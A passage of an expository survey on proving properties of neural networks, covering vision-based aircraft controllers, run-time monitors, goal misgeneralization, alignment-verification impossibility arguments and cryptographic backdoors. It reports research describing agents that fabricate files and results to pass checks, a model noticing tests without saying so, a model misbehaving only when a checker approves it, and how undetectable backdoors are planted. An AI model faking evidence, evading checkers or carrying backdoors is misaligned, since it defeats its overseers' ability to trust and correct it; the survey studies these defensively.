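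The proof divides the possible values of the aircraft's distance from the center line, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$, into 16,384 cells. For each cell, it calculates the smallest and largest steering angle that the joined network could produce, and uses this range to determine which cells the aircraft could reach next. It shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small, and that it is close to the center line within 16 seconds if that error is below 10 degrees.

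The proof assumes that, for every position and heading, the generative model can produce every image the camera might deliver. Katz and colleagues tested this by finding the closest generated image to each of the 10,000 training images. Most were similar, but the researchers expected few exact matches, so strictly speaking the theorem may not cover any of the original images. The training images also came from a flight simulator and showed only one 200-meter stretch of runway.

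The team had to simplify the task too. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how they reduced 200-by-360-pixel color images to 8-by-16-pixel grayscale images and replaced the original generative model with a smaller network that imitates it.

Lighting can undermine the assumption. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) examined a TaxiNet controller under simulated morning conditions. It found more starting positions that led to failure than there would be with perfect position estimates, particularly near the edges of the runway.

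*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids generating images by treating the network's estimates as random, so its conclusions are probabilities. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows for arbitrarily wrong estimates and looks for an assumption about them that would make the whole system safe, but someone still has to show that the real network satisfies that assumption.

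*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the generative model's arbitrary numbers $z$ with physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Its smallest model for the runway task has 50,000 weights and reproduces new simulator images more accurately than the original generative model, which has 2.76 million.

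They also analyzed a car that uses a color camera to brake for an obstacle. Of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, they proved 4,677 safe, found failures in 3,498, and left 1,825 unresolved. Probably no controller could have prevented most of these failures. The simulated car needs about 57 meters to stop from 30 meters per second at full braking, and by the same arithmetic, nearly a third of all the combinations leave too little room to stop.

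Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. Better images make it more plausible that the model matches the camera, but people can check this only against the images they have.

### Letting a simple monitor take over

Run-time assurance avoids having to prove anything about the network. A simple monitor watches the aircraft during operation and, before the situation becomes dangerous, hands control to a backup controller that engineers have verified. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup provably keeps the aircraft safe. The network may stay in control only if

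$$\text{every state the aircraft could reach before the backup takes over lies in } R.$$

If the monitor always enforces this rule, the aircraft stays safe whatever the network does, so the network can be of any size or design.

The first of three necessary conditions is a known safe state, or at least a maneuver that stays safe for as long as necessary. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in flight can't. The safe regions for ACAS X could meet this condition, with the test $?C$ as the monitor, but no advice passes the test if an intruder appears too late.

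The monitor also needs a reliable sensor that doesn't share the network's weaknesses. If the monitor estimated the aircraft's position from the same camera image as the network, low sun could cause errors in both. The 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous it can be to rely on one sensor.

Finally, the backup needs enough time to act. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 meters per second on a runway whose edges are 10 meters from the center line. The monitor measures the aircraft's position to within 1 meter, switching takes half a second, and the backup brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared. In the worst case, the aircraft is heading straight for the edge and needs

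$$1 + 5 \times 0.5 + \frac{5^2}{2 \times 2.5} = 8.5 \text{ meters}$$

to stop. The network may therefore steer only while the aircraft is within 1.5 meters of the center line. If switching took a full second, the aircraft would need 11 meters, and the monitor could never let the network steer. Engineers could allow more room by having the monitor check the heading as well, or by making the aircraft taxi more slowly.

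The method works best when danger is easy to define and measure. It can keep an aircraft on the runway, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will taxi to the right place.

### What aviation authorities ask for

DO-178C requires engineers to trace ordinary code to requirements, which they can't do for a network's individual weights. Christensen and colleagues report that the FAA and Europe's EASA have issued initial guidance on learned systems. EASA's concept paper extends the usual development process with steps for training and for checking the trained model. Applicants must provide numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data, check the model against a formal specification, and show that its behavior is stable throughout its intended operating conditions, including unusual cases.

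Proofs can supply some of this evidence. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace explored this in ForMuLA, a 2023 report on formal methods for learned systems. Its main example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that found that no single method is enough at every level of criticality, because proofs, monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some of the requirements.

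A joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to turn the guidance into an agreed process. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, still described it as forthcoming.

In research projects, engineers have shown that some learned systems, such as one that recognizes runway signs, can fit existing processes up to level C, where the worst effect of a failure is "major". These results do not generally permit the use of learned systems at that level. The more critical levels, A and B, will need new methods designed for learned systems. Collision avoidance falls within these levels because wrong advice could steer two aircraft into each other.

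## Can "pursues the intended goal" be stated as a property and proved?

The collision-avoidance proofs had an exact target, which was to keep two aircraft at least 500 feet apart. Goal-level assurance, meaning confidence that a system pursues the intended objective even in unforeseen situations, has no such threshold. We can look for what is missing by asking for stronger and stronger guarantees about a single learned system.

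CoinRun is a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and lava, and collects a coin. Here the player is an agent, a neural network that receives the picture on the screen and chooses the next move. The table lists five properties we might want to prove about this agent.

| Property | Example for the game agent | What it needs that the row above does not |
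|---|---|---|
| Stable output near one input | On one particular picture, small pixel changes never change the move | (Only the network, one picture and a distance) |
| Correct output near one input | The move is also the right one on all those pictures | The right answer for every covered picture |
| A rule over a whole region | Whenever lava is directly ahead, the agent jumps | A definition of "lava ahead" for pictures nobody has labeled |
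| Safety in a closed loop | From any permitted start, the agent never touches lava | A model of how the game responds to each move |
| Pursuit of the intended goal in unforeseen situations | The agent goes for the coin, even in kinds of levels nobody thought of | A formula for the intention, and a set of situations that includes the unlisted ones |

Researchers have proved that outputs stay stable around many thousands of single images, that the ACAS Xu networks obey certain rules, and that a few simplified vehicles stay safe in closed loop. A stronger guarantee in this table doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, an agent that never touches lava may still change its move when a few pixels change, as long as both moves are safe. But each row requires people to supply something more that isn't in the network's weights.

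### A proof that held while the digit changed

Stability and correctness are easy to confuse, because we usually assume that a small change to a picture doesn't change its correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on handwritten digits. They took a published classifier with a proof that it labels 87 percent of the test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a very large change, since 0.5 would be enough to turn any picture uniform gray.

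For each of 100 test images, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labeled a mix of altered and unaltered images.

The classifier gave 96 percent of the automatically altered images their original label, but it agreed with the people on only 63 percent of those images and 12 percent of the handmade ones. The theorem is true, and the network kept its answer as the theorem requires, but many of the pictures now showed a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

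Training for robustness made a network worse at recognizing when a digit had changed. Among images that people saw as a new digit after changes of at most 0.3, an ordinary network recognized the new digit 33 percent of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did.

A smaller radius avoids most of these cases, and the 8/255 that researchers often use for color photographs is far smaller than 0.4. But two changes of the same size can have very different effects on what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of equal Euclidean size to a photograph of a goldfinch. One adds noise that nobody would notice and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple, so any limit on Euclidean size that allows the first also allows the second.

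A better distance would always place two pictures of the same thing closer together than two pictures of different things. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because we could then store one labeled picture for each category and classify every new picture without error by giving it the label of the closest stored one. So even "correct output near one input" generally can't be specified exactly without already having a perfect classifier.

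### Running past the coin

The digit classifier's specification was wrong about where the correct label changes. A system can also learn the wrong objective even when its developers specified the right one.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to make rewarded behavior more likely. They rewarded the agents only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded.

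*CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random places, the agent got it in 59.13 percent of levels. That score does not by itself show partial success, because an agent that runs to the right will touch many coins by accident. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, and the difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

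Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In another game, the training target was a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in the training levels determined whether the color or the shape mattered, and only the developers could say which they had meant.

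More varied training can help a great deal. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game, agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Developers also can't vary the coin's position unless they realize that it might matter.

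### Two goals, one certificate

A small example shows why a certificate on the training levels can't tell a coin seeker from an agent that just runs right. Let a level be a line from 0 to 10. A network receives the agent's position $p$ and the coin's position $q$, and moves right if its score is positive and left if it is negative. Consider two networks:

$$s_{\text{end}} = 10 - p, \qquad s_{\text{coin}} = q - p.$$

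In every training level, the coin is at 10, so the two scores are identical. If each input can change by up to 0.4, the hardest training position is $p = 9$, where the first score can fall to $10 - 9.4 = 0.6$ and the second to $9.6 - 9.4 = 0.2$. Both stay positive, so the same theorem holds for both networks: at every whole-number position from 0 to 9, the network moves right despite any change of up to 0.4 in each input. If the coin is instead at 3 and the agent at 5, the first network's score is 5, so it moves right, away from the coin. The second network's score is −2, so it moves left and gets the coin.

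A closed-loop proof that covered only the training levels wouldn't help either, because both agents reach the coin in all of them. More generally, if two systems choose the same actions on every input in $D$, any certificate about their actions on $D$ is true of both or of neither.

A rule that covered other coin positions would distinguish the two networks. "If the coin is to the left, move left" is true of the second network and false of the first. CoinRun's program records the coin's position, so even the intended goal can be written as a formula stating that the agent reaches the coin in every level that can be completed. The game thus has a precise specification, and its program is an exact model of the agent's surroundings. The failure came entirely from the choice of situations, and a proof that covered only the same situations would not have ruled it out.

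Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal definition of pursuing a goal. They compare two explanations of a system's path through its surroundings, one in which it pursues some goal and one in which it follows an arbitrary set of reactions. Each explanation assigns the path a probability, and the system counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system is goal-directed in this sense but earns little reward. On a small grid where the goal could be any accessible square, the test correctly identified both an agent that headed competently for the wrong square and one that had memorized a route.

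The definition can even estimate which goal an agent has. If $\tau$ is the agent's path and $\eta$ stands for the probability of a goal before anyone has seen the path, then

$$\frac{\eta(\text{coin} \mid \tau)}{\eta(\text{end} \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid \text{coin})}{p(\tau \mid \text{end})} \times \frac{\eta(\text{coin})}{\eta(\text{end})}.$$

On the training levels, both goals make every path equally likely, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An observer who initially thought "coin" was nine times as likely as "end" will still think so after a million levels. The definition also needs a list of possible goals with starting probabilities. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this list is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes too large outside toy examples.

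Agarwal (2026) notes in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that two systems with identical outputs in every evaluation may have entirely different goals. The paper uses this point in an impossibility theorem, discussed in the next section.

### "Harm" and "what the user meant"

Nothing in an AI assistant's environment corresponds to the coin's position. Developers may want the assistant to avoid harm and do what its user meant, but there is no agreed formula for either. Agarwal argues that a figure such as "99% aligned" is therefore meaningless, because there is no defined target against which to measure the missing 1 percent. Agarwal also considers this gap permanent, since aligned behavior depends on human values that resist complete formalization. That claim is harder to establish, because the lack of a formula today doesn't prove that there can never be one. Still, attempts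 to write one quickly run into problems.

A natural formula for the harm that an action $a$ does to a person is

$$\text{harm}(a) = W(\text{baseline}) - W(a),$$

where $W$ measures how well off the person is and the baseline is what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the baseline is that the assistant does nothing. If it books the last seat on a train for its user, a stranger who would have taken that seat is worse off, so the formula counts the booking as harm. Most people wouldn't. If the assistant notices a gas alarm and keeps quiet, the formula finds no harm at all, because doing nothing is the baseline. We could choose another baseline, such as what a decent person would have done, but then "decent" needs a formula. $W$ is no easier, and predicting either outcome requires a model of the world.

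A user's intent can be undefined even in the user's own mind. Someone who asks for a hotel near the station may never have considered whether a noisy room would be acceptable. They could answer if asked, but until then there may be no fact for a specification to capture.

A common way around the missing formula is a learned judge. People rate many answers, and developers train a network $J$ to predict the ratings. The specification then becomes

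$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } D, \quad J(x, f(x)) \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a passing score. This is perfectly precise. Both $f$ and $J$ are functions with known weights, so we could join them into one network, as researchers did with the image generator and the steering network for the taxiing aircraft. If the result were small enough, a verifier might even prove the property.

The theorem would then guarantee a high score from the judge. To conclude that the answers are good, we would also need to know that

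$$J(x, y) \ge \tau \;\Rightarrow\; y \text{ is a good answer to } x,$$

and "good" is the word we couldn't define. The judge is itself a trained network, so it can have adversarial examples, and it can misgeneralize too. If the good answers in its training data were also the long ones, it may have learned to reward length. Training $f$ to score well makes this worse, because the training favors whatever the judge overrates. A proof about the score can't reveal any of this, since an answer that exploits a weakness in the judge satisfies the specification as well as a good one does.

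### Rules that cover part of the goal

Developers can prove something useful without a formula for the whole goal. A bank can forbid transfers above a limit without a general definition of harm, and developers can write similar rules for an AI agent. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks such rules for agents based on language models. A language model breaks the user's request into small facts that it can check against a record of what the agent did, and writes rules that connect them. A logic solver then determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

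In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on March 16, and a hotel for $300 from March 15. The solver checks

$$450 + 300 \le 800 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{check-in} \ge \text{arrival}.$$

The trip meets the budget rule but fails the date rule, so the system rejects it. A judge that just reads the whole record might overlook the one-day difference.

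The budget rule is a good partial property. It means the same to everyone, and the prices are recorded as numbers. It rules out one clear failure, overspending, but it doesn't capture the purpose of the request, since an agent that booked nothing would also satisfy it.

The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the date rule in the formula also accepts any later day. A booking from March 20 would pass and leave the traveler with nowhere to stay for four nights. If translating a two-line request into a formula can lose part of its meaning, translating a longer one is unlikely to be more accurate.

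Another rule, for ordering food, requires that a meal contain nothing the customer is allergic to. The formula is simple, but the solver needs as input whether a particular dish contains the allergen. If the menu doesn't list it, a language model has to supply the answer, and if that answer is wrong, the solver's reasoning will be valid but based on a false premise.

Agents can also fake the evidence. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which agents that couldn't complete a task created false files and invented results instead of admitting failure. A rule requiring a report is easy to state and check, but a fabricated report satisfies it.

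Zhou and colleagues report that their system improved accuracy by 16.6 percent on average over language models that judge the whole record directly. No formula defined the right verdicts in these tests, so three leading models voted on them. One of them, Claude 4.5 Opus, was also the judge in the main comparison. The mathematical guarantee covers only the step from the facts to the verdict, for one record at a time, after the agent has acted.

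Partial properties are therefore most useful when the relevant fact is recorded reliably and the agent can't alter the record. Some even cover situations nobody foresaw. For example, denying an agent permission to send email prevents it from sending any harmful email, but also blocks useful email. But for most of what an assistant does, people have to write a separate rule for each failure they can imagine. The agent that ran past the coin would have satisfied "avoid lava", "avoid enemies" and "reach the end in time", just as MCAS on the 737 MAX satisfied its rule about the reported angle.

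### Looking for the goal inside the network

If two networks behave differently in even one situation, their weights must differ. An agent that seeks the coin must therefore have different weights from one that runs right, even if they behave the same on every training level. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network's weights into steps that people can understand. Perhaps they could find the agent's goal in the weights and prove what it is.

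The CoinRun agents show that a learned system's estimates of reward may not reveal the goal it acts on, even though they look like a direct record of that goal. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was likely to follow from the current situation. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and highest right in front of the end wall. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been heading for the situations that the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

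Besides identifying numbers that look like a goal, a proof would have to show that they control the system's behavior in every situation the certificate covers.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an understanding of a mechanism into a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, calculated from the dimensions in the paper. The models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy.

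The researchers found that the attention layer in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so the largest number in the list usually dominates. The network then copies whatever received the most weight.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run the network on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ operations. Knowing the mechanism allows a shorter proof. Separating the part of the network that selects an input number from the part that copies it reduced the problem to inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent. Using more of the mechanism shortened the proof to $2^{21}$ operations but lowered the guarantee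 to 70.2 percent.

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete. Every part of the network contains small values that the explanation doesn't account for, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most damaging way. If 100 components each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.1, the total could reach 10, although independent errors would mostly cancel and usually leave about 1 or less. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle, and a large language model has far more components.

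*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test explanations of a network, because a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. The method is also not limited to small regions around chosen inputs. But it can prove only properties that someone can specify, and "the largest of four numbers" is very easy to specify.

### Proofs about parts of a language model

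*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose proofs about GPT-2's next word came up earlier, also covers the model's internal attention. Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention heads, which can each draw on different words. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, that attend to a previous occurrence of a repeated name. The paper tested, on 60 sentences, whether the word that receives the most attention from each head provably stays the same when the embeddings change slightly.

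For changes of up to 0.0005, the proof succeeded for head 0.10 on all 60 sentences and for head 0.1 on only one. For head 0.10, it still succeeded on 95 percent of sentences at 0.001, but on none at 0.002. Unlike the results for the whole model, these first-layer proofs don't depend on a safety factor chosen by testing. They also show a difference between two heads that earlier work had put in the same category. But even the largest of these changes is too small to turn one word into another.

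A stable mechanism may also be unimportant. In a toy model with 1,218 weights and two heads, one head's attention was provably more stable than the other's. The stable head did nearly nothing, while the less stable one served its function of tracking the content of the input. The model was more resistant to attack with the stable head removed than with the other removed.

For larger models, researchers often study a substitute, a second network trained to imitate one layer using mostly inactive features that people can label, such as "pathogen" or "workplace". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* examines whether these substitutes are reliable. Ladner and Althoff give an example in which a safety auditor sees features for growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After a minor rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

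They measured this in five families of language models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a sentence was reworded. In GPT-2's least stable layer, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 0.27, meaning eight or nine of the 20 features were shared. After a full paraphrase, the overlap was 0.05, or about two features. Gemma 2, a newer model with two billion weights, had higher overlaps with the same kind of substitute: 0.62 after a synonym replacement and 0.33 after a paraphrase.

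Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far a substitute's output can differ from that of the layer it imitates. In GPT-2, the bounds were large throughout and grew in later layers. Attacks also found large differences there, so loose bounds don't explain the result. Retraining one substitute with the verifier's calculation built in reduced the bound by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the 20 main features provably stayed active under rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself reacts strongly to rewording, in which case an accurate substitute should too.

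These single-layer proofs would extend to the whole model only if every state that one layer can produce lay within the region already verified for the next. For layer 6, the verified region was about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff also point out that a faithful substitute can lack a feature for what an auditor needs to see.

Some leading laboratories no longer make it their main aim to explain a network completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what matters. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic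 Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing, and that researchers are finding simpler explanations that match the networks more rigorously. If that continues, it could also help with proofs, because unexplained values weakened the guarantees of Gross and colleagues.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. During a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped uncover cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. However, the training rewards accurate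 reconstruction and doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers check them by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

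## Is certifying goals impossible in principle?

Nobody has a formula for what the developers of an AI assistant intend. Several papers argue that even with one, it would be impossible to certify that a system is aligned, meaning that it pursues what people intend. The papers rely on established theorems about computation, cryptography and information, but these theorems rule out less than the papers conclude.

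### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial behavioral property. A property is behavioral if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never gives a harmful answer" is such a property under any sensible definition of harm.

The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever gives a harmful answer. Take a program $M$ and an input $i$, and build a new program that silently runs $M$ on $i$ and then gives a harmful answer. The new program gives that answer if $M$ stops, and never gives it if $M$ runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether $M$ stops on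 $i$, which no procedure can do for every program and input.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct way to defeat a checker. An AI model could contain a copy of the checker, run it on the model's own code, and misbehave only if the verdict is "aligned".

Every checker therefore fails on some program, but this doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. The compiler CompCert accepts source programs of any length, and its correctness is a behavioral property of the kind Rice's theorem covers. Its developers could still prove the compiler correct because they needed a proof for only one compiler, not a method that works for every compiler.

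Melo and colleagues want to build AI systems in a similar way, by starting with components that provably have a property and combining them with operations that provably preserve it. Which operations work depends on the property. If two components each output at most 1, choosing the larger output preserves that limit, but adding the outputs can exceed it.

### Networks that always stop

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always stops. If the input has $L$ bits, a checker can run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and compare each output with the specification. Whether the network meets the specification is therefore decidable, which means that some procedure always answers the question correctly. For a small color photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection, $L$ is 24,576, so nobody could finish checking every input.

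Melo and colleagues propose that every AI system be guaranteed to halt. Chatbots already do, because the software cuts off their answers after a set number of tokens. An agent that runs a language model in a loop might not, so they suggest adding either a counter that forces it into a final state or a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any reward. They write that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, but stress that it doesn't make a system aligned.

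Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to decide whether it is harmless. Consider a program that reads a number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, and gives a harmful answer only if $M$ has stopped by then. It halts for every $n$, but it is harmless for all $n$ only if $M$ never stops. Deciding whether it is harmless is therefore as hard as the halting problem. The inputs must also be limited in length, as in Melo and colleagues' example.

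Transformers show the same pattern. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text once and either accept or reject it. They asked whether a given transformer accepts any text at all, because many safety questions reduce to this one. The question is undecidable for idealized transformers with unlimited precision and texts of any length, even though these transformers always halt. It becomes decidable if the texts have a maximum length or if the transformer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do.

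Decidable questions can still take far too long to answer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines a simplified transformer in which each attention head selects a single token. In the worst case, the memory needed to decide whether such a transformer accepts any text grows exponentially with its size. One reason is that the length of the shortest accepted text can grow like $2^{2^N}$ for a transformer of size $N$. If the upper exponent is 10, this is more than $10^{308}$ tokens, far more than any user could type. A realistic limit on length therefore removes many of the hardest cases, though the problem remains NP-complete.

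### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that the halting proposal helps only with a fixed system. An AI that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting process. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a supervising AI wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be just as general and would need auditing too.

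This result also concerns arbitrary rewrites. A system could be designed to install a new version only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that the version's outputs are safe and that it keeps the same installation rule. If the first version is safe and the proof system is sound, every later version is safe too. The system would have to reject some safe improvements because it lacked a proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as a sacrifice of generality, but the theorem doesn't show how much capability the system would lose.

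The same paper uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So some safe programs may have no safety proof in a given formal system. But a program that engineers want to build, and can design with a proof in mind, need not be one of them.

### The verification trilemma

Agarwal argued in March 2026 that no verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

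- Soundness: it certifies only aligned systems.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

A method for certifying goals can be any two of sound, general and fast. An exhaustive method can be sound and general but slow, a method for a limited set of inputs can be sound and fast, and a learned score can be general and fast but is sometimes wrong. The argument that no method can be all three has three parts, one for each pair of properties.

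The first part is correct. A sound and general procedure would have to give the right answer for every network, which is NP-hard for simple networks and undecidable for idealized transformers. But "generality" here includes completeness, which means approving every network that has the property. Without completeness, a verifier can be sound and fast and cover all inputs. For example, it could approve a network only if its last step clips the output to between 0 and 1. This check is almost instant for a network of any size and proves that the output stays in that range for every input, although it rejects networks that stay in range for other reasons. Agarwal acknowledges in a remark that allowing such rejections avoids the impossibility, but the paper's discussion of what remains possible covers only limits on the inputs.

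For the second part, Agarwal points out that swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes a network's internal values but none of its outputs. A sound verifier has to treat both versions alike. Agarwal then assumes that two networks with identical outputs on every input can differ in alignment, so the verifier must be wrong about one of them. However, Agarwal assumes in the first part that alignment depends only on a network's outputs. No property can meet both conditions, so the combined theorem doesn't apply to anything.

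The evidence for the second assumption is also weak. Three of the four lines of research that Agarwal cites concern systems that match only on training or test data. For example, the game agents that ran past the coin once it had moved did not match a coin seeker on every input. The fourth line shows that networks with identical outputs can work differently inside. But if their outputs match on every possible input, they also match in every unforeseen situation. The internal difference could matter if someone trained the networks further, but then the certificate would have to cover that training too.

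The third part of the argument is that a verifier with limited running time can examine only finitely many inputs, so a system could misbehave on the others. This is true of testing, but a proof that uses the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, the formula $f(x) = \max(0, 2x + 1)$ shows that the output is never negative, whatever the value of $x$.

It is still true that no fast method gives the right answer for every network unless P = NP. Großmann (2026) cites this known result in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* as a limit on general guarantees, but notes that it concerns the worst case and doesn't make every restricted system hard to verify.

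### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Worst-case results leave open whether the networks people actually train are hard to check. Cryptography provides examples of training methods that ordinarily produce hard-to-check networks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the requested amount.

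One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The network treats part of each application as a possible signature and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which this network's answer differs from the original's. Someone who inspected the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

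The other version stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights, but it works only for certain networks with one hidden layer. The training method fills this layer with random numbers. A dishonest trainer instead chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, and uses the pattern to change the network's answer on any input. Distinguishing these numbers from honestly chosen ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

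This has a striking consequence for certificates issued after training. Suppose that honest training always produced robust networks, and that $V$ is an efficient, sound verifier of robustness. It can never certify a backdoored network, because a small change to any input can alter that network's answer. If it certified honest networks noticeably often, it would be a way to tell the two kinds apart, which is impossible by assumption. Therefore

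$$\Pr[V \text{ certifies an honest network}] \approx \Pr[V \text{ certifies a backdoored one}] = 0.$$

The verifier would almost never succeed, even though every honest network was robust.

A sound proof that an input's label stays the same within some distance still rules out every backdoor that would change the label within that distance, whoever trained the network. The result also concerns particular training methods, while certified training produces networks for which proofs often succeed.

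*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to many deep networks. The method requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one, and stronger compression makes the two harder to tell apart. Unaltered networks of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but finding them without the key is believed to take too much computation.

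### Ways around undetectable backdoors

A customer could require cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The customer would also have to control the random numbers, because tampering with them is enough to plant the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and their colleagues warn that such proofs take much more computation than the training, and that they help less when the company also chooses the training method.

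Randomized smoothing can neutralize a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, but a trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can design the backdoor to need larger changes.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. They compare this to washing your hands without seeing the germs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and is wrong on 15 percent of inputs. To calculate 7 + 5, we pick a random number such as 61 and have the program calculate 7 + 61, 5 − 61, and the sum of the two answers. The correct answers are 68, 44 and 12. Each calculation looks random, so an attacker can't target the sum we care about. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45 percent, so if we repeat this with many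 random numbers, the majority answer will almost certainly be right.

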